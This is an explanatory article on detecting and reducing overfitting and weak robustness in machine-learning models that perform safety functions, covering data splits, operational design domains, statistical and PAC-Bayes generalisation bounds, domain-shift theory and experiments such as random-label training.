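# Detecting and reducing overfitting and weak robustness in machine-learning models used for safety

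## What overfitting and weak robustness are, and why they matter in safety functions

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build software that recognises pedestrians, engineers collect pictures with and without pedestrians, and a computer adjusts a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs match the labels on the pictures. This process can leave two faults in the model, overfitting and weak robustness. An overfitted model does well on the examples it was built from but worse on new ones, because it has fitted peculiarities of the original examples that do not recur. A model with weak robustness may do well on new examples but fail when rain, a dirty lens or a deliberate trick changes the input.

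Overfitting and weak robustness are a nuisance in a music recommender, but they are more serious in a model that performs a safety function. A safety function is one whose failure can lead to harm or whose job is to prevent harm. Automatic emergency braking in a car depends on spotting a pedestrian in the camera image, and a miss can lead to a collision. An aircraft collision-avoidance system warns pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A sepsis alert in a hospital uses pulse, temperature and laboratory results to estimate whether a patient's reaction to an infection is becoming life-threatening, and calls a nurse or doctor. Engineers can build each of these systems around a trained model.

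Formal definitions of a safety function differ. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, repeats the definition in the older standard IEC 61508, under which a safety function achieves or maintains a safe state of some equipment in respect of a specific hazardous event. Braking fits this definition easily, since the equipment is the car and the safe state is a car that has stopped in time. A sepsis alert fits less well, because a patient is not equipment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, defines a safety function by purpose. A system fulfils one if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems meant only for convenience or efficiency do not meet this test, but a system whose malfunction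 would endanger health and safety still qualifies as a "safety component".

In safety engineering, "training errors" are faults that training leaves in a model, and these are the subject here. The statistical term "training error" instead means the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. A model with a training error of zero in this statistical sense may still have many faults from training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "errors" in the safety-engineering sense in its 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications, where "learning assurance" means the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process.

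Overfitting and weak robustness are systematic faults. A worn-out sensor fails at random, but a fault in a network's weights produces the same failure whenever the same input arrives, in every copy of the product, until somebody changes the model. A second identical copy used as a backup therefore gives no protection against such a fault.

### How training works, and why it needs three data sets

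The usual method is supervised learning, in which every example carries the right answer. Take n pairs of an input x (a camera image) and a label y (1 if the image shows a pedestrian, 0 if not). The model is a function f(x; w), where w stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, often millions of them. At the start the weights are random and the outputs are useless. A loss function turns each output into a penalty. Under the common logarithmic loss, a model that gives a picture of a pedestrian a probability of 0.3 incurs a penalty of −ln 0.3, about 1.20; at a probability of 0.4 the penalty drops to about 0.92. The average over all the examples is

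L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

and the computer works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all of them a small step downhill:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the step size. The computer repeats the step thousands or millions of times, usually on a small batch of examples each time. Developers then typically freeze the weights. EASA's paper covers only models frozen at approval, and ISO/IEC warn that a model that keeps learning in service drifts away from the behaviour the engineers tested.

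This loop uses only pictures from the training set. A low loss shows that the adjustment worked on those pictures, and a sufficiently large model can achieve it by memorising them. Suppose a sepsis model's training records include each patient's admission number. The model could memorise the outcome for each number and score perfectly on past patients, but be useless for new ones.

Developers therefore split their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, and the validation set to choose between versions of the model and to choose settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the step size or the number of layers. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to measure the finished model's performance. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the AI Act's definitions, makes the same division, with validation data used to help prevent underfitting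 or overfitting and testing data used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

The third set is needed because choosing the version that scores best on the validation examples is a kind of fitting to them, even though they played no part in setting the weights. If 50 versions of a detector all have a true error of 5% and are scored on 1,000 validation pictures, chance alone moves each score by about 0.7 of a percentage point either way. If the versions err independently, the best of the 50 will show an error of around 3.5%, and a developer who reports that figure will understate the true error. Its error on fresh test pictures would be closer to 5%.

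The data sets in the split must also be independent. EASA treats two data sets as independent only if they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence, which rules out putting neighbouring frames of one video in both. The terminology can also mislead, because some authors swap "validation" and "test", and in medicine "external validation" means testing a finished model on patients from elsewhere.

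### Reading the three error rates

Suppose three pedestrian detectors, built from the same pictures, have the following invented scores. The generalisation gap is the error on new data from the same source minus the error on the training data. The test-set error is an estimate of the error on new data.

| Model | Training error | Validation error | Test error | Estimated gap | What the pattern suggests |
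|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 19% | 19% | 1 point | Underfitting: poor even on the examples it was built from |
| B | 1% | 12% | 13% | 12 points | Overfitting: much of what it fitted does not hold in new pictures |
| C | 4% | 5% | 5% | 1 point | A reasonable fit to this source of pictures |

Google's teaching material for developers draws the same contrast. An overfit model performs very well on the training set but poorly on new data, while an underfit model performs poorly even on the training set. EASA attributes underfitting to bias, which is error from wrong assumptions in the learning process, such as assuming a straight line when the data follow a curve. It attributes overfitting to variance, which is excessive sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training set. If the developers retrained A and B on a different sample of pictures, A would change little and B would change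 a lot.

The gap between training and test error is not enough to show which model is better. A and C have the same gap, but A is nearly four times as likely to be wrong. A fourth model with 0% training error and 4% test error would have a larger gap than C but would be the better detector. B counts as overfitted because C, built from the same pictures, shows that 5% test error is attainable. Without such a comparison, the diagnosis is less certain, because some tasks have a minimum error that no model can beat. Early sepsis, for example, can resemble other illnesses so closely that no model could separate them from the available measurements. Developers try to reduce overfitting like B's with early stopping (ending training where validation error was lowest) and regularisation (any change to training meant to lower error on new data).

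### Three ways an input can go wrong

All of these figures come from data of one origin, collected in one way. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs are disturbed. EASA defines it more broadly, as the ability to maintain performance "under all foreseeable conditions", which includes generalisation. That wording may change, since EASA has put a Proposed Issue 03 of the paper out for consultation. The narrower definition is more useful for telling the faults apart.

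Ordinary disturbances, such as rain, blur, sensor noise or a scratched lens, come from the environment or the equipment. Deliberate disturbances come from an attacker looking for inputs that the model gets wrong. An input changed slightly for this purpose is called an adversarial example. EASA describes images projected onto a runway, which could lead a landing-guidance system to alert the pilot to an object that is not there. Testing with random noise tries only a sample of the possible changes, so it can miss the worst ones, which an attacker would search for.

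EASA states one version of the requirement as a formula, which it calls stability of the model:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

If two inputs are closer together than δ, their outputs must differ by less than ε. This condition, which concerns fragility, can be proved or refuted for a given network, but it has limits. A model that returns "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies it. Heavy rain can also change nearly every pixel, which puts the image far outside any small δ, even though a human driver still sees the person in the road. EASA separately defines stability of the learning algorithm, which concerns overfitting and means that the model produced changes little when the training data change a little.

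Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was developed on, even if no individual input has been disturbed. For example, a hospital may order a certain blood test only for patients the doctors are already worried about, so the presence of a result predicts sepsis. If the model is moved to a hospital that tests everyone, the presence of a result no longer predicts sepsis, even though every record is correct. In its glossary, EASA describes data from another time, environment or set of conditions as likely to be out of distribution. However, EASA defines generalisation capability in terms of unseen data in operation and assumes that those data come from the same distribution as the training set. Much of the difficulty in applying test results to operation comes from that assumption.

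### Stating where the model is meant to work

Engineers limit the problem by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work. EASA's version includes the operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them. For a pedestrian detector, the domain might include light above 1 lux, rain up to 10 mm an hour, and speeds up to 60 km/h, or up to 40 km/h when rain exceeds 5 mm an hour. Because the domain includes distributions as well as ranges, a car that moves from a dry city to a wet one can leave the domain even if every value stays within its range.

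Road-vehicle engineers tend to build the operational design domain from scenarios. For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla, Pai and colleagues, 2023) proposes starting from the data and the dimensions along which they vary. Engineers have not yet settled on a method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. It derives the model's domain from a concept of operations, the operating conditions of the whole system and a breakdown of the system's functions.

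Once the domain is written down, unusual inputs can be classified against it. An edge case has a rare value for one parameter, such as very low light. A corner case has rare values for at least two at once, such as very low light in heavy rain. An outlier falls outside the range for at least one parameter. What EASA calls a novelty is more troublesome, because it involves something the domain's writers did not name and so could not exclude. For example, mud on the lens violates none of the limits above, because they don't cover the state of the lens.

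### A small gap in a fragile model

Suppose engineers train a pedestrian detector on 20,000 pictures and test it on 5,000 others, all taken on sunny afternoons. Pedestrians in these pictures cast sharp shadows, so the detector learns to treat a dark patch joined to an upright shape as a very reliable sign of a pedestrian. Its training error is 2.0% and its test error is 2.1%, a generalisation gap of only 0.1 percentage points. But when a cloud covers the sun, the shadows vanish and the error rises to 35%.

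The numbers are again invented, but the mechanism is general. The gap is measured between two samples from one source, so it cannot reveal reliance on anything the two samples share. Another 100,000 pictures from sunny afternoons would reduce overfitting but leave the shadow problem unchanged. Testing on pictures taken under cloud would expose the problem immediately, so fragility needs its own tests even when there is good evidence that a model has not overfitted.

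### Where the other 5% falls

Even a correct overall accuracy figure doesn't show where a model fails, which a safety engineer needs to know. Suppose a detector has 95% accuracy on 10,000 pictures of pedestrians, 500 of them taken at night in rain. Its 500 misses could be spread evenly, with about 25 in the rainy night pictures. The same accuracy could also come from a detector that misses the pedestrians in all 500 rainy night pictures and detects them in all the others.

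Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, an alert that never sounds is 95% accurate but misses all 50. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and enough of them may lead staff to ignore the alert, but a missed case can be fatal. ISO/IEC define risk in functional safety as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If p(c) is how often condition c occurs, e(c) is the error rate in that condition, and s(c) is the harm an error does there, then average error is Σ p(c)·e(c). Risk is closer to Σ p(c)·e(c)·s(c), which includes the severity that an accuracy score omits.

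Clustering also makes a camera's many frames less reassuring than people often assume. At 30 frames a second, a detector processes ten frames of a pedestrian in a third of a second. If it missed 5% of frames independently, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten trillion. But the ten frames show the same person in the same dark coat under the same broken street lamp, so whatever makes the model miss the person in the first frame will probably make it miss them in the tenth.

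Training pushes errors towards rare conditions. ISO/IEC warn that learning from ever more observations can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. The formula for the average loss, L, shows why. If very low light and heavy rain each occur in 1% of pictures, independently, then about ten pictures in 100,000 show both. Those ten supply only one ten-thousandth of the terms in the average, so the computer can lower L by improving its results on almost any other pictures. Ten pictures are also too few to test with, because a detector that misses a quarter of pedestrians in such conditions would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen.

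### What different evidence can answer

Evidence gathered before release can reduce these doubts to different degrees. Statistical theory provides generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on error on new data, but these assume that the new data come from the same source as the old. Researchers can run controlled experiments, training models that differ in one respect, to establish whether a technique reduces overfitting or fragility on the data and disturbances they chose. A mathematical proof can settle whether any change to an input, up to a stated size, alters a particular network's answer, which no amount of sampling can do.

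Other evidence comes from new data. Researchers can collect a new test set using the original procedure and score existing models on it to find out whether their success on a much-used benchmark came partly from long tuning to that benchmark. External validation tests a finished model on data from another place, time or population, so it measures performance under distribution shift directly. In a safety case, engineers use the results they have to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and an assessor can check the argument for missing steps. Observation in use is the only one of these methods that records what the model did in operation, including under conditions nobody had listed, but by then people are already exposed to the risk.

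## What theory can guarantee about errors on new data

Generalisation bounds put an upper limit, with a stated probability, on how often a trained model will be wrong on new inputs. The strongest of the simple bounds requires only a test set that nobody used to build or choose the model. Developers can apply it without knowing how the model works internally.

### What an untouched test set guarantees

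Suppose a finished detector gets 300 of 10,000 test pictures wrong, an error of 3%. The true error, over all the pictures the same source could supply, may be somewhat higher or lower, because the 10,000 are only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. For n independent test cases, each either right or wrong,

P(|ê − e| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

where ê is the error on the test set, e is the true error and ε is any margin we care to name. For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

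ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014

The developers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of 3%. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so it holds for a network with a billion weights as well as for a hand-written rule. The margin does depend heavily on the number of test pictures, and halving it takes four times as many. A claim about part of the test set can use only the pictures in that part. If 500 of the pictures show rain at night, the margin for those conditions is 6 points, and if only ten do, it is 43 points.

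Hoeffding's inequality also gives a higher limit than necessary when errors are rare. If the detector had got only 1% of the pictures wrong, the upper limit would be 2.4%. The Chernoff bound, a related result whose margin depends on the observed error, would give about 1.3%.

These margins apply to one model, chosen before anyone looked at the test set. If the developers score 1,000 models on the same 10,000 pictures and keep the best, the winner's score will probably be too good, as it was for the best of 50 detectors on one validation set. The union bound allows for this. It states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 5%, each model may have a chance of only 0.005%, which gives

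ε = √(ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / 2n) = √(10.6 / 20,000) ≈ 0.023

The margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points. Because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models, even a million models would raise it only to 3.0. This calculation is valid only if the developers fix the list of models before scoring any of them. If they design each new model in response to the last one's test score, the calculation has to include every model they might have designed, and only re-tests on new data can show how much reusing the test set misleads in practice.

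### How many trials a low failure rate takes

A margin of a percentage point or two is useless for a function that may fail once in a million uses. For rare failures the calculation starts from a test with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a rate below one in a million, developers need about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

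The trials have to be independent, so three million camera frames are not enough. A camera running at 30 frames a second records that many in only 28 hours. For a pedestrian detector, a separate encounter with a person is closer to an independent trial than a single frame is.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They calculated how far the cars would have to drive, using the 2013 failure rates of human drivers in the United States as the benchmark.

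| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
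| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Over 8.8 billion miles, one would expect 96 deaths, the number needed to estimate the rate to within 20%. The safer the cars are, the more miles of driving it takes to show it. After any change to the model that might alter its failure rate, the miles have to be counted from zero again.

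Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars drove 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. That is about 62% of the smallest mileage figure for deaths, and the cars drove those miles in service, when the public was already exposed to any risk.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objects that nobody would build a car knowing so little about it. Developers have other grounds for confidence before the first test drive, and the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

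Suppose, for example, that engineers are 90% sure that a detector fails once in ten million encounters, and assign the remaining 10% to a serious design fault that makes it fail once in 100,000. After 300,000 encounters without a failure, the probability of the fault drops from 10% to about 0.6%. By the rule of three, the test alone supports a rate of only one in 100,000. The stronger conclusion depends almost entirely on the initial 90%, and the test does not justify that number if the engineers had no good basis for it. The same post criticizes claims of great safety that rest on far too little evidence.

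### Why counting weights fails

Every labelled picture held back for testing is one that training cannot use, so theorists have looked for bounds on the error on new data that developers could compute from the training data alone. Such bounds are difficult to obtain because training picks the model for its performance on those same data. The same problem arose in choosing the best of 1,000 models, but training chooses from vastly more.

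We can apply the union bound to a small network with 471,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits. There are about 2 to the power of 15 million possible networks of this kind. With 55,000 training examples, the margin is 9.7, which means the true error is at most 970 percentage points above the training error. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it is no lower than a limit that holds without any data, such as 100% for an error rate.

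Capacity is a better measure than a raw count of weight settings, because many settings produce the same behaviour. The standard measure of capacity is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane have a VC dimension of 3, since a line can split three well-placed points into any two groups but cannot do this for any set of four. In bounds based on the VC dimension, the margin grows roughly as √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples, so these bounds are useful only when n is much larger than V.

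Neural networks rarely satisfy that condition. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that a network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights. They used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network with only 72 units in its first layer has more weights than that, which makes the bound vacuous. For the networks they trained, the best known upper limits on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

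A useful bound on the gap between training and test error must take account of the result of training, as well as the size of the network and the number of examples. In another experiment, Dziugaite and Roy repeated a test by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, training two networks of practically the same size, one on the true labels and one on random labels. Both fitted their training pictures almost perfectly, with errors of 0.1% and 0.7%. On test pictures, the network trained on true labels had an error of 1.8%, and the one trained on random labels had an error of 50.8%, no better than chance. A bound that depends only on network size and the number of examples has to hold for both networks, so it can never be much below 50 percentage points, however carefully it is calculated.

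### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds do this (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They apply to a randomised model, which draws a fresh set of weights from a probability distribution Q every time it makes a prediction. In simplified form,

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

Here e(Q) is the randomised model's average error on new data, ê(Q) is its average error on the n training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. P is another distribution over the weights, which the developers must fix before they see the training data. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as Q concentrates on weights that are unlikely under P.

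This divergence replaces the count of possible networks. If training ends in a broad region where many neighbouring weight settings work about equally well, Q can spread over the whole region and the divergence stays small. If the network works only at one exact setting, as might happen when it has memorised its data, Q has to be narrow and the divergence is large.

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks in the ordinary way, then used gradient descent to minimise the bound itself by adjusting the centre of Q and the spread of each weight. They centred P on the random initial weights. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each bound held with probability 96.5%.

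| Network and labels | Weights | KL(Q‖P) | Test error of the randomised network | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | Vacuous |

The bounds for all six networks trained on true labels fell between 16.1% and 22.3%. The simplified formula gives a looser bound of about 24% for the smallest of these networks. The network trained on random labels has a divergence nearly 40 times as large as that of its counterpart trained on true labels, so this bound separates learning from memorising. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), these were the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks.

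These bounds are still less useful to a safety engineer than a test set. They are roughly five or six times the measured error and cover the randomised network rather than the one that would go into a product. The 10,000 test pictures gave an upper limit on the original networks' error that was only half a percentage point above the measured 1.3% to 1.8%.

### Bounds for larger models

Researchers have since extended the method to bigger networks and harder data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) lists non-vacuous bounds for image networks of up to 20 layers, and one for error under adversarial attack. Most of these bounds still apply only to randomised networks. Biggs and Guedj obtained bounds for non-random networks in 2022, but only for a special type with one hidden layer.

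For language models, the main tool has been compression. Fewer bits can encode fewer possible models, so the penalty for choosing one of them is smaller. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain a non-vacuous bound for LLaMA2, a large language model from Meta, after reducing each weight to one of four values (2 bits). According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, the bound applies to the compressed version and may not hold for the original.

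There is also some doubt about what tight compression bounds explain. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) analysed an earlier bound of this kind, published by Lotfi and colleagues in 2022 for image networks. They found that most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose towards the test error as the amount of data grew. The divergence term, which should reflect how hard the task is, hardly changed with the amount of data. The bound is still valid, but it mostly measures how much compression damages the network.

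The newest bounds for language models can be non-vacuous, meaning better than random guessing, and still be weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss in bits, where fewer bits mean better predictions. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and 7.37 measured on the data. Random guessing gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of about one in 50,000. The bound guarantees a typical probability of about one in 29,000, while the measured loss corresponds to one in 165.

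The bound for Google's larger Gemma-2B is better, at 13.60 bits against 17.97 for guessing. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, Gemma's bound rises to 15.42 and stays non-vacuous, but GPT-2's rises to 20.11, which is worse than guessing. Even a tight bound of this kind would limit only the average loss over all text, not the share of dangerous requests that a safety filter lets through.

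A useful guarantee is easier to get when developers leave the language model's weights unchanged and only choose its prompt, the instructions it receives. If the prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the union bound has to cover 50,000²⁰ prompts, but the margin depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only 216. With 10,000 labelled examples the margin is about 10 points. With 100 examples it is 105 points, so the bound is vacuous again. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses the case of few examples with PAC-Bayes bounds and a better-informed P that gives plausible prompts more weight from the start. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the method to models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

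### Which measures track the gap

A bound that is too loose to certify anything might still help developers choose between training methods, if networks with lower bounds also had smaller generalisation gaps. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures that might predict this gap, some taken from bounds and some from experience.

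The researchers varied seven features of a network and its training, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, using three values for each. They trained the resulting 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Repeating runs and training on a set of house-number pictures brought the total to over 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the gap between training and test error.

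They then compared the networks in pairs. A measure scores +1 for a pair if the network with the higher value also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs is Kendall's τ, so a perfect measure scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.

| Measure | What it is based on | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | How small a worst-case change to the weights spoils the training result | 0.484 |
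| Path norm | Products of weights along all routes from input to output | 0.373 |
| PAC-Bayes, basic form | Tolerance to random changes in the weights | 0.293 |
| VC dimension | Capacity of the architecture | −0.251 |
| Distance from the starting weights | How far training moved the network | −0.263 |
| Spectral bound | How much each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 |

A τ of 0.484 means that the best measure in the table ordered about three in four pairs of networks correctly. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and this ranking scored 0.438. The measures at the bottom of the table tended to predict larger gaps for networks that had smaller ones. VC dimension did this because it is higher for deeper and wider networks, which tended to have smaller gaps. The spectral bound,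 a well-known theoretical result, ordered roughly three in four pairs incorrectly.

A high τ can also be an accident. A measure that registered nothing except depth would score 0.362, simply because depth affects the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one feature and averaged the results over the seven features. The depth-only measure fell to 0.11 in this stricter test, while scaled sharpness scored 0.516. It did much worse for some features than others, though, with 0.148 when only the dropout rate changed. (Dropout switches off random units during training.)

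The main criticism was of averaging results across training conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin, Neal and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 measures derived from the same study across many separate training conditions. Each measure had at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. An average doesn't show these failures, so developers working with one product under one set of conditions can't tell from it whether a measure that is usually right will be wrong in their case.

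Zhang and Louis found that even small changes in training could greatly change the path norm, which had done fairly well in Jiang's study. They trained a standard image network on pictures of clothing and switched from one common optimiser to another, keeping the learning rate the same. With little training data, the path norm dropped from about 100,000 to about 0.1, though the test error barely changed. They also proved that, in many modern networks, one can enlarge the weights, and so raise any measure based on their size, without changing any prediction.

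Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, raised a more basic objection. As Zhang and Louis summarise it, no bound can be close to the true error in every case for networks with far more weights than training examples. Zhang and Louis prefer a bound built on the functions a network can represent, which correctly ranked three data sets by difficulty. But this bound relies on a mathematical stand-in for the network and ignores how developers trained the network, so it cannot help them choose a training method.

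### When the new data come from somewhere else

All of these bounds, including those from an untouched test set, assume that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. That assumption often fails in operation. The detector built on pictures of sunny afternoons had a test error of 2.1% on 5,000 pictures. Hoeffding's inequality would have given an upper limit of about 4% on its error, but only for new pictures of sunny afternoons. Its error was 35% on pictures taken under cloud.

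Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for a model h that moves from a source S, where developers trained it, to a target T, where people use it. It covers yes-or-no decisions and holds with probability 1 − δ:

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½D + 4√( (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ

The target error e_T(h), meaning the error in use, is at most the source error e_S(h) plus three terms. D measures how much the source and target inputs differ, relative to the class of models under consideration. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The square root term accounts for estimating D from m source inputs and m target inputs, and V is again the VC dimension. λ is the lowest combined source and target error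 that any single model in the class could achieve.

Developers can estimate D without labels, but they need inputs from operation. They can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two sets of inputs are. Ben-David and colleagues tried this with models that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. The estimated distance between product categories tracked the loss in accuracy when they trained a model on one category and tested it on another.

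The bound was a poor numerical guarantee. For books and DVDs, the distance to clothing reviews was already above one half, and the researchers acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. They also left out the square-root term, which would have been about 9.7, given their models' VC dimension of 1,601 and around 5,000 unlabelled reviews per category.

The numerical value of D is nearly useless for large networks. If the class contains two networks that agree on every sunny picture and disagree on every cloudy one, ½D equals 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, even for a detector that works perfectly on cloudy pictures.

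Measuring λ requires labelled data from operation. Ben-David and colleagues assumed it was negligible for the reviews, reasoning that words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a saucepan. They also observed that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a model from another domain.

In a hospital, the assumption could be badly wrong. Suppose a sepsis model moves to a second hospital whose patients have the same distribution of measurements, but whose doctors use a newer definition of sepsis that changes the correct answer for one patient in ten. D is zero because the inputs match. Yet any model must be wrong about each of those patients at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 10 percentage points. Even a million unlabelled records from the second hospital would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to check the model's alerts against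 that hospital's own diagnoses.

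## Experiments on detecting and reducing overfitting

Dziugaite and Roy's random-label test on handwritten digits repeated an experiment from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Zhang and colleagues took the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They trained the same networks with the same settings as before. Guessing would get 10% of new pictures right.

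| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (an image network with 1.65 million weights) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer (1.21 million weights) | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only slightly longer. The result also held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels there and got 0.11% of the test pictures right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also tried replacing the photographs, rather than the labels, with random noise. The networks fitted this training set perfectly too, and began fitting it sooner than with random labels, possibly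 because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

A model with 100% training accuracy can therefore have a test accuracy of 86%, 51% or 10%, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence of success on new data. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. This is about 102,000 weights for their version of CIFAR-10, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many. Training does not confine a large network to simple solutions, because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, random labels would then have produced a high training error.

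### Reading learning curves

Developers look for overfitting by plotting the training loss and the validation loss after every epoch (one pass through the training set). If both losses level off at a high value, the model is underfitting. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise, the model has begun to overfit.

Accuracy alone can hide overfitting because it may change little as validation loss rises. In a small CIFAR-10 run in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), the training loss fell from 1.81 to 0.16. The validation loss reached its lowest values around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13, but validation accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 73.6% between epochs 6 and 9.

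Loss and accuracy differ because accuracy ignores confidence. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 at epoch 6 and 0.001 at epoch 9. Its answer is wrong both times, but the logarithmic loss triples, from 2.3 to 6.9. This matters if other parts of a system use the probability. For example, a car might slow down when its detector gives a 60% probability that the road is empty, but not when it gives 99.9%. Developers therefore need to plot the loss as well as the accuracy.

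### Cross-validation

A single small validation set gives a noisy estimate of error. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the data into k parts and train k models, leaving out a different part each time and testing the model on it. Every record therefore serves once as test data. Suppose the five parts of a sepsis dataset are five hospital wards, and the errors are 5%, 4%, 5%, 4% and 12%. The mean is 6%, but the 12% error suggests that patients in the last ward differ from those in the other four. All of one patient's records must stay in the same part, or the model may recognise the patient instead of the illness.

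Cross-validation takes a lot of computation, since a model that takes 14 hours to train needs 70 hours for five folds. It also estimates how well a training procedure works rather than a particular set of weights. Developers usually retrain on all the data afterwards, so none of the folds tested the model they deploy.

### Shuffling the labels

Developers can repeat the random-label experiment on their own data. If the network fits the shuffled labels, its training error is not evidence of how well it will perform on new data. This result doesn't mean that the network has overfitted the true labels. The Inception network that memorised 50,000 random labels also reached 86% accuracy on new pictures when it was trained on the true labels.

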